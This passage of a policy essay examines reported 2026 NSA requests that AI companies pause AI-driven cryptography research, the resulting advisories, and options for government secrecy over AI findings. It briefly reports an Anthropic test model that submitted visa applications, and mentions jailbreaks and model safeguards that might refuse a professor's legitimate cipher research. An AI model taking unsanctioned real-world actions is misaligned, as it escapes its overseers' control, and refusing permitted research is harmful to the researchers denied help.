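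Judge Patel ruled for Daniel Bernstein in 1996. President Clinton then moved control of most civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 Patel found that the new rules were unconstitutional for the same reason. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion over who could publish it. The rules also set no firm deadline for a final decision and gave applicants no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court.

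The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they could, the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, letting people post encryption source code online without a licence if they notified officials. The case went back to Patel, who dismissed what was left of it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the disputed rules against Bernstein's work.

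The withdrawn opinion binds no court, and other judges may follow Patel's rulings but don't have to. The Sixth Circuit set a firmer precedent in 2000, when it held in a similar case, *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code. That decision binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but it did not settle whether the licensing rules were constitutional.

Model weights are harder to defend as speech than Snuffle was, because people do not read billions of numbers to learn one another's ideas. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. A paper explaining how to train a model is ordinary scientific writing, so requiring a licence to publish it would face the objection the Justice Department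 raised in 1978, whatever the courts decide about weights.

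## The NSA's 2026 request to pause AI cryptography research

In the summer of 2026, leading AI companies began telling the US government that their models were getting unexpectedly good at the mathematics behind encryption. The NSA asked them to stop that research, and by December the agency was considering rules to control it. The companies and the government have confirmed that AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use. Public knowledge of the request and the proposed rules comes from news reports, most of them based on anonymous sources.

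### The findings and the pause

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately while testing models they had not released. In the companies' joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic said it runs such tests to learn what a model can do before its release and to find weaknesses early enough to give defenders time to act. The companies dated the discoveries only to "recent months".

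VandeHei, who does not name his sources, says the first conversations took place in the summer. At least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

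His account is compatible with the official one, because a new mathematical idea can make attacking a cipher take thousands of times less computation and still leave the attack impractical for anyone. Outsiders don't know how much the required computation has fallen. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards or explained whether the findings break them completely or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them.

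The fullest account of the pause is a Reuters report of 6 December, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work effectively stopped in November. One of the two people said Anthropic's had been in a "holding pattern" since October. Reuters did not say when OpenAI paused, but The Information had reported on 30 November that it had done so recently.

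The *New York Times* had linked the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to the NSA three days before Reuters added Google. The newspaper's sources said the agency also wanted the companies to limit any further research to a small team working closely with the NSA, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). If so, some work may have continued under NSA oversight. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied.

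The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters. OpenAI referred the reporters to the joint statement, which does not mention a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming a pause when he said on a 6 December podcast that the government had decided it should make some choices about this research.

### The lattice papers

On 30 November, during the reported pause, Anthropic published research by one of its models on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST, the US standards agency, based two of its post-quantum standards on these problems: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, counted four papers. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems.

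Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reports that Anthropic first shared its findings privately with several outside cryptographers in November. On 26 November, *Nature* ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. Then a website appeared for a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, listing respected cryptographers and promising a statement. People took the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe. A day later, Anthropic released the papers and the group released its assessment.

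The group found no practical break of any standard in use. The new attack would take more computation than previously known attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and it would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. The group expected the attack to improve but advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, reached a similar view in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). The attack applies to certain "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes keys shorter and encryption faster. She wrote that it does not weaken systems built on unstructured lattices or improve on the known attacks that use ordinary computers. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in lattice cryptography's reputation because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products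 for computing on encrypted data, and most such products depend on lattices. However, her conclusions match the review group's.

Anthropic has said that the lattice papers have nothing to do with the weaknesses it withheld. It has not published a rule for deciding which results to release, but two differences probably mattered. Nobody can carry out the published attack, while the withheld findings affect encryption that people use now. Engineers adopting lattice systems can also choose a better type of lattice and key size if they know where the mathematics is weaker, whereas the owner of an older system needs to know only that it should be replaced.

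If Anthropic stopped its cryptography research in October, the lattice results must have come before the pause or not been covered by it. The only early readers of the papers Knodel mentions are cryptographers, so it is unclear whether the NSA also reviewed them.

### The warning of 2 December

Two days after the lattice papers came out, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. In consultation with the companies, the agencies assessed that these advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

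In a separate, more urgent notice the same day, the NSA (2026) told the owners of national security systems, which include those that hold classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It advised them to list everywhere they used vulnerable encryption and to look first at equipment that would be hard to update. For instance, some devices have a built-in check that their software is genuine. If that check depends on a weak cipher, the owner may have to replace the hardware.

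The agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages and hoping to read them later. A software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has installed the fix, but new encryption doesn't protect messages already recorded. Anyone who learned the companies' methods in 2030 might still be able to read a message from 2026. This is the best reason for keeping the methods secret long after the public learns that the weaknesses exist. It also gives the NSA, which collects foreign communications itself, a reason to want the methods.

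Eight large companies, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, endorsed the warning that day. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). The Register reported that British officials then confirmed an undisclosed discovery and said they saw no immediate threat, as quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

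NIST published a short statement late on 3 December. Soghoian (2026) observed in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards after reviewing the research Anthropic had reported, but did not appear to address the private disclosures. NIST also announced that it would soon set earlier dates for retiring the older standards.

Some outsiders knew details they could not share. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed on "something" and that it was a big deal. He advised people to assume that the problem affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main kinds of public-key encryption on the web. Soghoian understood that those with the details had promised to keep them secret and would risk being shut out of the most important event of their careers if they talked.

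Others tried to work out the secret from the warning. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved, including some that websites widely use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular encryption library, studied which methods the guidance flagged and guessed that the secret involved a particular family of elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him something similar. No official has confirmed either account. The guesses still show how hard it is to give useful advice about a weakness without pointing to it. The government's affidavits in the *Progressive* case similarly revealed that Howard Morland had found the right design.

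The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, complained that people were reading too much into the advisories, which he considered a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Soghoian worried that organisations would panic and replace their encryption without proper planning and testing, causing important systems to fail. An operator who knew which cipher was affected, and how badly, could decide what to fix first. Without those facts, the safest but most disruptive course is to replace everything at once.

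### The joint statement of 5 December

On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had made the discoveries. The White House promoted the companies' statement together with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes this as a coordinated attempt to calm people after a week of mixed messages. A US official said that nobody's bank account was being drained and nobody needed to hoard food.

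The companies acknowledged consulting the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods, the names of the affected ciphers and the exact dates of the discoveries. They gave no reason for withholding the dates, but may have done so because a date would show roughly which generation of model had made each discovery, and so how good a rival's model would need to be to repeat it.

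Even without dates, the announcement was useful to rivals. A foreign laboratory that had never considered attacking these ciphers now knows that two American companies attacked them successfully. The government and the companies evidently decided that warning the owners of vulnerable systems mattered more. They probably had little choice by then, because rumours had already started.

The companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and to move the most critical systems sooner.

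They are also making it harder to use their commercial and internal models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards have to distinguish attackers from people checking that a cipher is safe, and both groups often ask the same questions.

### The rules under consideration

Reuters' two sources said that the NSA was weighing sweeping restrictions and had shared its proposals with AI companies. They described three:

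- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI-backed code-breaking.
- Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The third is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic say they are already doing. The other two would change how the companies work. Employers ordinarily require a clearance for access to government secrets, but here a clearance would control access to research that a company had funded and done itself. According to Reuters, the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

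Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant its proposals as formal requirements, what legal authority it would use, how widely the proposals would apply or which agency would enforce them. "Significant" could mean a practical attack on a cipher that banks use or any new theorem about one. The proposals might cover only the three companies that have paused, or they might also cover smaller developers, university groups that use commercial models, and anyone who downloads an open model.

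Reuters judged that a clearance requirement would be the most stringent American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs. The export rules of that period mostly restricted the spread of working encryption, while the new rules would restrict research into finding weaknesses in encryption.

Learning of a weakness before anyone else would put the NSA in an awkward position, because the agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. It could warn the people affected or quietly exploit the weakness. The government makes that choice about software flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Soghoian considers the process tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it even covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take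 part in such decisions.

He also raised the possibility that the NSA had known about these weaknesses for years and kept them secret for its own use. He offered no evidence, and only people with access to classified information could say whether it was true. The agency did issue a public warning this time, within months of hearing from the companies.

### For and against the pause

On the podcast, Altman defended the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and a special case because of the government's strong interest in encryption. He thought officials were right to decide how companies conduct this research and who sees the results. His position is partly persuasive, because a company cannot weigh a weakness in a common cipher against the intelligence that the NSA might gain or lose. But he was speaking about cryptography and did not offer the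 government the same authority over the rest of OpenAI's research.

VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials also worried that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. This fear explains why the NSA would ask for a pause even though the companies had no plans to publish their methods. Secrecy did not stop Linwei Ding from copying Google's data-centre designs, but a pause would mean there was no new research to steal.

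Soghoian told Reuters that the restrictions were bound to fail, because foreign companies would be free to do what American ones could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The discoveries give his view some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately within a few months. GCHQ's secret work on public-key cryptography had not stopped Diffie and Hellman from having the same idea. But both companies have models ahead of almost everyone else's, so their experience does not show how soon a weaker laboratory would find similar weaknesses.

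Goldwasser welcomed closer cooperation between the companies, the security agencies and cryptographers. She accepted that people who find a dangerous weakness may need to delay its release until others can prepare, but she distinguished this from slowing down discovery. People trust modern ciphers because many others have tried and failed to break them. Banning such attempts would leave any weaknesses in place and make users less likely to know about them.

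The companies cited her argument in their joint statement and added that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". Johnson reads this as resistance to restrictions on their research. The statement is hard to reconcile completely with Altman's remarks, published a day apart from it. OpenAI seems willing to let the government decide who sees a finding but less willing to stop looking, though it has reportedly accepted both restrictions, at least for now.

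Soghoian is probably right that others will find the weaknesses eventually, but the NSA could accept this and still want a pause. A delay would help if people used it to replace vulnerable encryption before anyone hostile could break it.

Going by the reported figures, the margin seems narrow. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If Anthropic's models had found a weakness by October, a Chinese laboratory with that lag could have a model capable of finding it by January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic, which know exactly what the problem is, expect to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer. The 90-day estimate is rough, because such comparisons usually use open and publicly available models, while the American companies used unreleased ones. A foreign laboratory would also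 have to choose to look for the weakness and pay for the computing.

### Two months' work and the foreign staff

The same source said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months of work to the pause, and compared this with the company's 90-day lead. The comparison exaggerates the loss, which would be about two thirds of the lead on those figures. The pause covered cryptography research, and Anthropic presumably continued to improve its models in other ways. The pause reduced its lead in finding weaknesses, which matters to defenders but has little effect on sales.

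Reuters' sources said that AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated. One complained that American companies were at a virtual standstill just when everybody was asking how strong the old ciphers were. The companies' models might have helped to answer that question and to test the post-quantum replacements, which organisations are being urged to install quickly but have had far less scrutiny than RSA.

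The clearance rule could exclude foreign staff from the research. AI companies employ experts from all over the world, but the government ordinarily gives clearances only to US citizens. A company would have to seek exemptions or confine key research to Americans. One source said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work, which they could then no longer read.

Such a mathematician would still remember the idea, and unless she had signed a secrecy agreement, she could go home and continue the research at a foreign university or company. The rule might therefore send some of the people who know most about the weaknesses to the countries it was meant to keep from finding them.

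### NSA checks on unreleased models

Companies may have been deferring to the NSA on more than cryptography. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and occasionally slows them down. He says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and says it is not entirely clear why officials keep it quiet.

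VandeHei does not name the models or the companies, or explain what happened to a model after the administration rejected it. No other report or official statement discussed here confirms his account. The White House's executive order of June 2026 only encourages developers to let the government see advanced models 30 days before release. If the administration has been rejecting models on that basis, the companies may have complied without any legal duty to do so.

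VandeHei calls what he found "smart, proactive thinking", but secrecy makes his judgement hard to check. Publicity helped George Davida get his secrecy order lifted in 1978, but a company hoping to get its next model through the NSA's review has good reason not to complain in public.

### Compared with 1981

Under the voluntary procedure of 1981, the NSA had to reach authors through professional societies, and any author could ignore its request. In 2026 it could cover most of the relevant American research by talking to three companies. Each company could stop its entire staff's work, whether or not individual researchers agreed.

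The request may affect university researchers even if the NSA never contacts them. Limits on what customers can do with a model would apply to a professor studying a cipher as well as to a criminal trying to break one. The professor could still publish whatever she liked, but the best available model might refuse to help with her research.

The NSA also asked for much more in 2026 than it had in the 1980s. An author in the 1980s had already done the research, and at worst the agency wanted changes, a delay or no publication, so the author could still build on the result. In 2026 it asked AI companies to pause the research itself. A pause prevents discoveries that would help defenders as well as those that would help attackers, and no reviewer can weigh them against each other because they have not been made yet. Nothing in the reports suggests that the NSA has paused its own code-breaking.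 A long pause at the AI companies could help it recover some of the lead that its mathematician Robert Kibler had expected to shrink.

Neither request had a clear basis in law. In 1981 researchers knew that the NSA had considered asking Congress for compulsory review and that the arms export rules might cover their papers. The AI companies had other reasons to cooperate. They wanted the government's goodwill on future rules and, if VandeHei is right, its approval for their next models. Like Xerox in 1989, each had a business to protect. They may also have agreed with the NSA about the danger, since they had reported it.

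In 1981, academics debated the review procedure openly, and the NSA later disclosed roughly how often it objected. In 2026, the conversations about the request stayed secret for months, and the public learned of it from anonymous sources.

The cryptographers of 1981 would almost certainly have published their papers if the NSA had not asked to see them, whereas the AI companies probably would not have published their methods, at least until most people had changed their encryption. The lattice papers show that Anthropic is willing to release a result when it considers the danger small, so it might have revealed more in time. But the government did not have to talk the companies out of an early announcement. According to VandeHei, the NSA's warning on 2 December came sooner than the companies had expected.

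## What government restriction would add, and who would enforce it

A government secrecy rule makes a difference when the owner of a result would otherwise share it or guard it badly. Frontier companies rarely share their training methods on purpose, though they may guard them badly. University researchers and open-weight developers share a great deal on purpose, so a rule would affect them very differently.

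| Group | What company secrecy already achieves | What a government rule would change |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | Most methods and the best weights stay private for as long as that pays | Companies could lose the choice to publish later, and might all have to meet one security standard |
| Departing staff | Trade secret law protects copied files well and remembered ideas poorly | Prosecutors could act without the employer's help, and staff might need permission to discuss a method |
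| Universities | Almost nothing, unless a company's confidentiality terms apply | Officials could delay or stop papers that the authors want to publish, subject to the First Amendment |
| Open-weight developers | Training data and some methods stay private, but the model does not | Officials could stop new American releases, but not recall old ones or stop Chinese ones |
| Foreign laboratories | They trail by a few months on public measures | Little would change directly, though better security could reduce theft |

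A publication rule would affect universities most, though they now have less of what officials would want to protect. In 1976 two people at Stanford could change cryptography with a paper. Testing an idea about frontier AI at full scale takes thousands of chips, which few universities can afford. Companies still adopt ideas from university groups, but officials who read only university papers would miss most of the important work.

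An American ban on open releases would also not stop foreign ones. The best open model in early December 2026 was Chinese, so people could still have downloaded it even if Washington had banned American releases that autumn.

### Aschenbrenner's case for government protection

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the best-known argument for government protection in June 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he warned that American companies were giving China the means to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people. Spies could steal model weights or "algorithmic secrets", the main ideas behind the next generation of models. He thought the ideas needed protection sooner than the weights. GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much, but researchers were already developing the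 methods he expected to lead to AGI.

Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 each year. A country two years ahead in algorithms could therefore match a rival with ten times as much computing power, and a country four years ahead could match one with 100 times as much. He estimated that American chip export controls perhaps tripled Chinese laboratories' computing costs. Jared Kaplan later said that algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities, which supports Aschenbrenner's emphasis on ideas.

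Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that some talked about them at parties in San Francisco. But he thought that probably only dozens at each company needed to know how a given breakthrough worked in detail, so the company could vet and monitor them closely. He pointed to trading firms that keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation.

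That example suggests that companies can do a lot on their own. Aschenbrenner agreed that they could probably resist ordinary industrial espionage, but not an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence. He argued that only the government could vet staff intensively, threaten them with prison for leaks and draw on the NSA's knowledge of how states attack. He wanted security eventually to include data centres cut off from outside networks, researchers working in rooms built for classified material, and constant attempts by the NSA or a similar body to break in.

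He compared the situation to 1939, when the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission and Niels Bohr insisted that physics must never become secret. Secrecy helped partly because German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and turned to scarce heavy water instead. They could have discovered the correct result themselves, but keeping it secret was still useful while they were mistaken.

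*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) took up the argument and also warned that if the government built a national AI project from existing components, it might install Chinese "trojan horses" in its own data centres. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years, so government control would not make the work secure quickly.

Part of Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up poorly. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and he listed reinforcement learning among the candidates for the next breakthrough. Seven months later, DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning method, having found some of the core ideas independently. Tighter security at San Francisco laboratories would not have prevented that. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, the three-month gap between the best open and closed models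 in December 2026 corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in computing power (10^0.125), far below the factor of 10 to 100 he hoped to protect.

The gap would also be small if American secrets had been leaking all along, as he feared. The value of tighter secrecy depends on how much of China's progress came from theft and how much from its own research, which outsiders cannot determine.

In an early reply, *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI was imminent rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The objection has less force now that AI models have solved the Navier–Stokes problem and found weaknesses in working encryption. The case for protecting such findings also does not depend on when AGI arrives.

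### What a rule could add

The government can help most with security against spies. A company that accepts slower research in exchange for better security may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If every company had to meet the same standard, none would fall behind another by meeting it. Aschenbrenner argued that the country would be better off with 90 percent of its speed and a lead it could keep than with full speed and no lead.

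His comparison assumes that rivals would steal everything. Suppose instead that a foreign laboratory three months behind kept advancing at its old pace through its own work. If American companies slowed by 10 percent, the laboratory would catch up in 30 months. The extra security would be worth the delay only if preventing theft of ideas slowed the laboratory by more than 10 percent.

The research institute RAND has described five levels of security for model weights. The highest, SL5, is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. In 2025 *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post from a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimated that frontier companies were at least several years from even a minimal version of SL5. Some of the equipment RAND recommended did not yet exist. A talk called *Security* describes the SL5 Task Force, about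 40 people from across the industry who want to give American laboratories the option of reaching SL5 within three years.

The task force's existence suggests that companies can develop a common standard without a law. But they could decline to use it, and a law could require them to follow it. That law would cover buildings, networks and hiring, so it could address much of Aschenbrenner's concern about spies without letting officials read or block anyone's papers.

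Government vetting would help because officials have intelligence files that employers cannot see. It would have done less against Linwei Ding, who started copying documents three years after Google hired him. Catching him earlier would have required continued monitoring, which an employer can do itself. Vetting also produces files worth stealing. Situational Awareness lists the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government among successful spying operations.

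Harsher penalties would probably add little, since a trade secret thief already faces ten years in prison. A new law could do more by letting officials order people who innocently received a stolen method not to pass it on. Current trade secret law does not punish recipients who had no reason to know the method was stolen. The new law could also let officials inspect a company suspected of using a rival's secrets, which xAI could not do at OpenAI. Foreign recipients would remain out of reach unless they travelled or needed American money or technology.

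A company may also change its mind about secrecy, and only the government could then stop it from publishing. This power would often be of little use for training methods, because companies have the strongest reason to publish once their rivals have caught up, and by then several organisations know the method. It could be more useful for findings. A company that broke a widely used cipher, for example, might want the credit long before banks and hospitals had replaced it.

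Secrecy that outlasts a company's commercial interest also matters mainly for findings of that kind, because a training method from 2026 will probably be obsolete well before an ordinary classification order expires.

Officials already see some dangerous findings because companies volunteer them. A legal duty to report would also cover companies that preferred to say nothing, but it might discourage companies from looking for such findings. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about their progress on code-breaking and then had to stop the work. Another company that expected the same treatment could avoid it by not testing its models on ciphers.

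### What restriction would cost

Christopher Soghoian objected to the NSA's proposals because foreign laboratories could make the same discoveries while American ones waited. This objection is weaker against rules that stop theft than against rules that stop research. A foreign laboratory that can't steal discoveries has to spend time and computing power making them itself, whereas a pause in American research puts no such burden on it.

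Restriction could also leave fewer people able to check the work. Outside evaluators can test a company's safety claims only if they have enough information, and under classification they would need clearances to get it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposed safeguards for a single large project. Staff would have to report at regular intervals, when computing use crossed set thresholds, and when a model showed worrying abilities. The project would also have formal channels for dissent, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and emergency pauses that technical staff as well as managers could start.

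Those measures would help engineers who trusted the people receiving their complaints, but they would not replace the kind of publicity that helped George Davida. An engineer bound by a secrecy law could go to prison for taking her complaint to a reporter.

Strict security may hinder safety research more than the work that makes models stronger. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* explains that much safety research involves testing how the newest model behaves, so many people need access to it, which strict security limits. Researchers would have to wait for permission to run experiments and use tools, and could discuss ideas with fewer colleagues. Those who study a model's internal workings might be unable to take their data out of the secure system, because it could reveal too much about the weights. They might also be unable to use the newest models as assistants. The post still concludes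 that a company building something so dangerous should accept these drawbacks.

The effect on foreign researchers would depend on how narrowly officials drew the rule. A clearance requirement covering only the few dozen people who know a method in detail would exclude fewer foreign researchers than one covering a whole research department, but it might exclude some of the people who invented the method.

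Peter Jordan raised an unusual objection in a forum post, *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*. If anyone could easily steal any trained model, nobody would have much reason to pay for training one, so strong security might speed up the race by making training a better investment. Theft that easy is an extreme case, however. Companies invest heavily even though rivals catch up within months, which suggests that a short lead is profitable enough to justify the spending.

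### Treaties that would limit AI research

Aschenbrenner wanted secrecy so that the United States could stay ahead. Other writers want governments to stop certain research everywhere, because they think nobody can safely build AI far more capable than people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that publishing research on more powerful and efficient AI techniques should be illegal.

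Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, drafted a treaty on these lines in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are used.

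Such a treaty would answer Soghoian's objection if it worked, because Chinese laboratories would have to stop too. But inspectors could monitor chips much more easily than ideas. A large data centre uses a great deal of electricity and needs equipment from a few suppliers, while a mathematician can improve an algorithm at home. To enforce the ban on research, governments would have to rely on interviews, informants and prosecutions, and each would suspect the other of continuing the research in secret. The drafters admitted that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

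Supporters can reply that the treaty need not catch every idea. If nobody may use enough chips to test a method at full scale, a secret improvement on paper is less dangerous. That argument weakens as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. The limits on chips and on research would therefore depend on each other.

### Possible enforcers

The NSA has the expertise. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at its Fort Meade compound, according to VandeHei. Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA's director uses classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government test those models early.

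The White House order requires only consultation with the Commerce Department on the design of this system. It also states that the section does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before someone develops, publishes or releases an AI model. The NSA would therefore need another source of authority to impose the clearances it is considering. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests, however, that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Davida worried that voluntary review of cryptography papers could also lead to stronger controls.

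Because the NSA might also want to use the findings it was hiding, someone outside the agency would need the power to overrule it.

The Commerce Department has much stronger legal powers, because its export controls cover technology that companies develop with their own money. According to Geo News, the department has historically guarded against the spread of American technology and cryptography. But its controls do not cover discussions among Americans or published research. Its list of controlled technology is also public, so officials would have to describe a secret method well enough for companies to recognise it without telling rivals what to look for.

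The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has expertise in testing models, but its Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls. An effective system would need the two offices to work together, probably with the NSA's help on ciphers.

The Patent Office has passed sensitive applications to defence agencies for decades, but an AI company can avoid its secrecy orders by not applying for a patent.

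The Energy Department has the broadest secrecy statute, but it covers only nuclear information. If a company's AI model produced a method for building a better nuclear weapon, the result would be Restricted Data under the government's reading of the statute, even if no official had seen it. The department's weapons laboratories have experts who could recognise such a result. The department has no similar authority over a training method or a broken cipher.

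Research funders can attach conditions to grants, as the National Science Foundation did with Leonard Adleman's. They have the experts and contacts to reach many university researchers easily. But President Reagan's 1985 directive limits what funders can demand for unclassified work, and a frontier company that pays for its own research can ignore their conditions.

The companies can act faster than any of these agencies because they control the computers and employ the staff. In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that has not signed has no obligations under the accord, and signatories may revise their practices when competition gets harder.

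Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the AI industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar organisation in finance, FINRA. FINRA can fine stockbrokers or bar them from the business, and these threats work because the law requires most brokerages to join. Without such a law, a company expelled from an AI body could carry on as before. The body's largest members might also write rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

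### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI, on 4 October 2026. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says it coordinates federal AI policy and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Clayton chairs it, and the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

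The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules.

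Michael is responsible for a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and similar problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action.

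None of this gives the Force its own power to keep research secret. Its larger influence could come from deciding which agency should act. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced his appointment. The Pentagon can write secrecy terms into its contracts. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive the public, possibly including one that publicly promised to follow the accord and didn't. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which has the best existing legal power over privately developed technology.

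The planned reporting system would also affect what officials know more than what the public knows. A company could report a break-in promptly and still publish its research the next day.

### How many reviewers a system would need

An agency that revived prepublication review would have to hire people to read the papers. Researchers post tens of thousands of machine-learning papers a year on the preprint site arXiv. If reviewers read 50,000 papers a year and found problems at the 1982 rate of two in 46, or about 4.3 percent, they would flag about 2,200.

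Suppose a specialist needs four hours to read each paper, and each problem paper takes another 40 hours for a second opinion, discussions with the author and a written decision. The first readings would take 200,000 hours and the extra work on problem papers about 87,000. At 1,600 hours a year each, the agency would need 179 full-time reviewers. On the same assumptions, the 46 papers the NSA had handled by 1982 would have taken 264 hours, less than seven weeks' work for one person.

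| Papers covered | Papers a year | Share with problems | Problem papers | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All machine learning | 50,000 | 4.3% | 2,174 | 179 |
| All machine learning | 50,000 | 1% | 500 | 138 |
| Three frontier companies | 1,000 | 4.3% | 43 | 4 |
| Three frontier companies | 1,000 | 25% | 250 | 9 |

The figure of 1,000 company papers is also an assumption. Reviewers in a system covering the whole field would spend most of their time on papers that turn out to be harmless, so a lower rate of problems would not reduce staffing much. AI models could reduce it more. If they cut the first reading to half an hour of a specialist's time, the agency would need 70 reviewers at the 1982 rate.

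That rate is an unreliable guide. Two problem papers out of 46 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 15 percent even if the sample had been random, and it was not, because authors chose whether to submit their papers. The NSA was also looking for threats to codes, a subject its staff knew well. But machine learning papers cover crop yields and film recommendations as well as training frontier models, and officials have not agreed on what a dangerous AI paper would contain.

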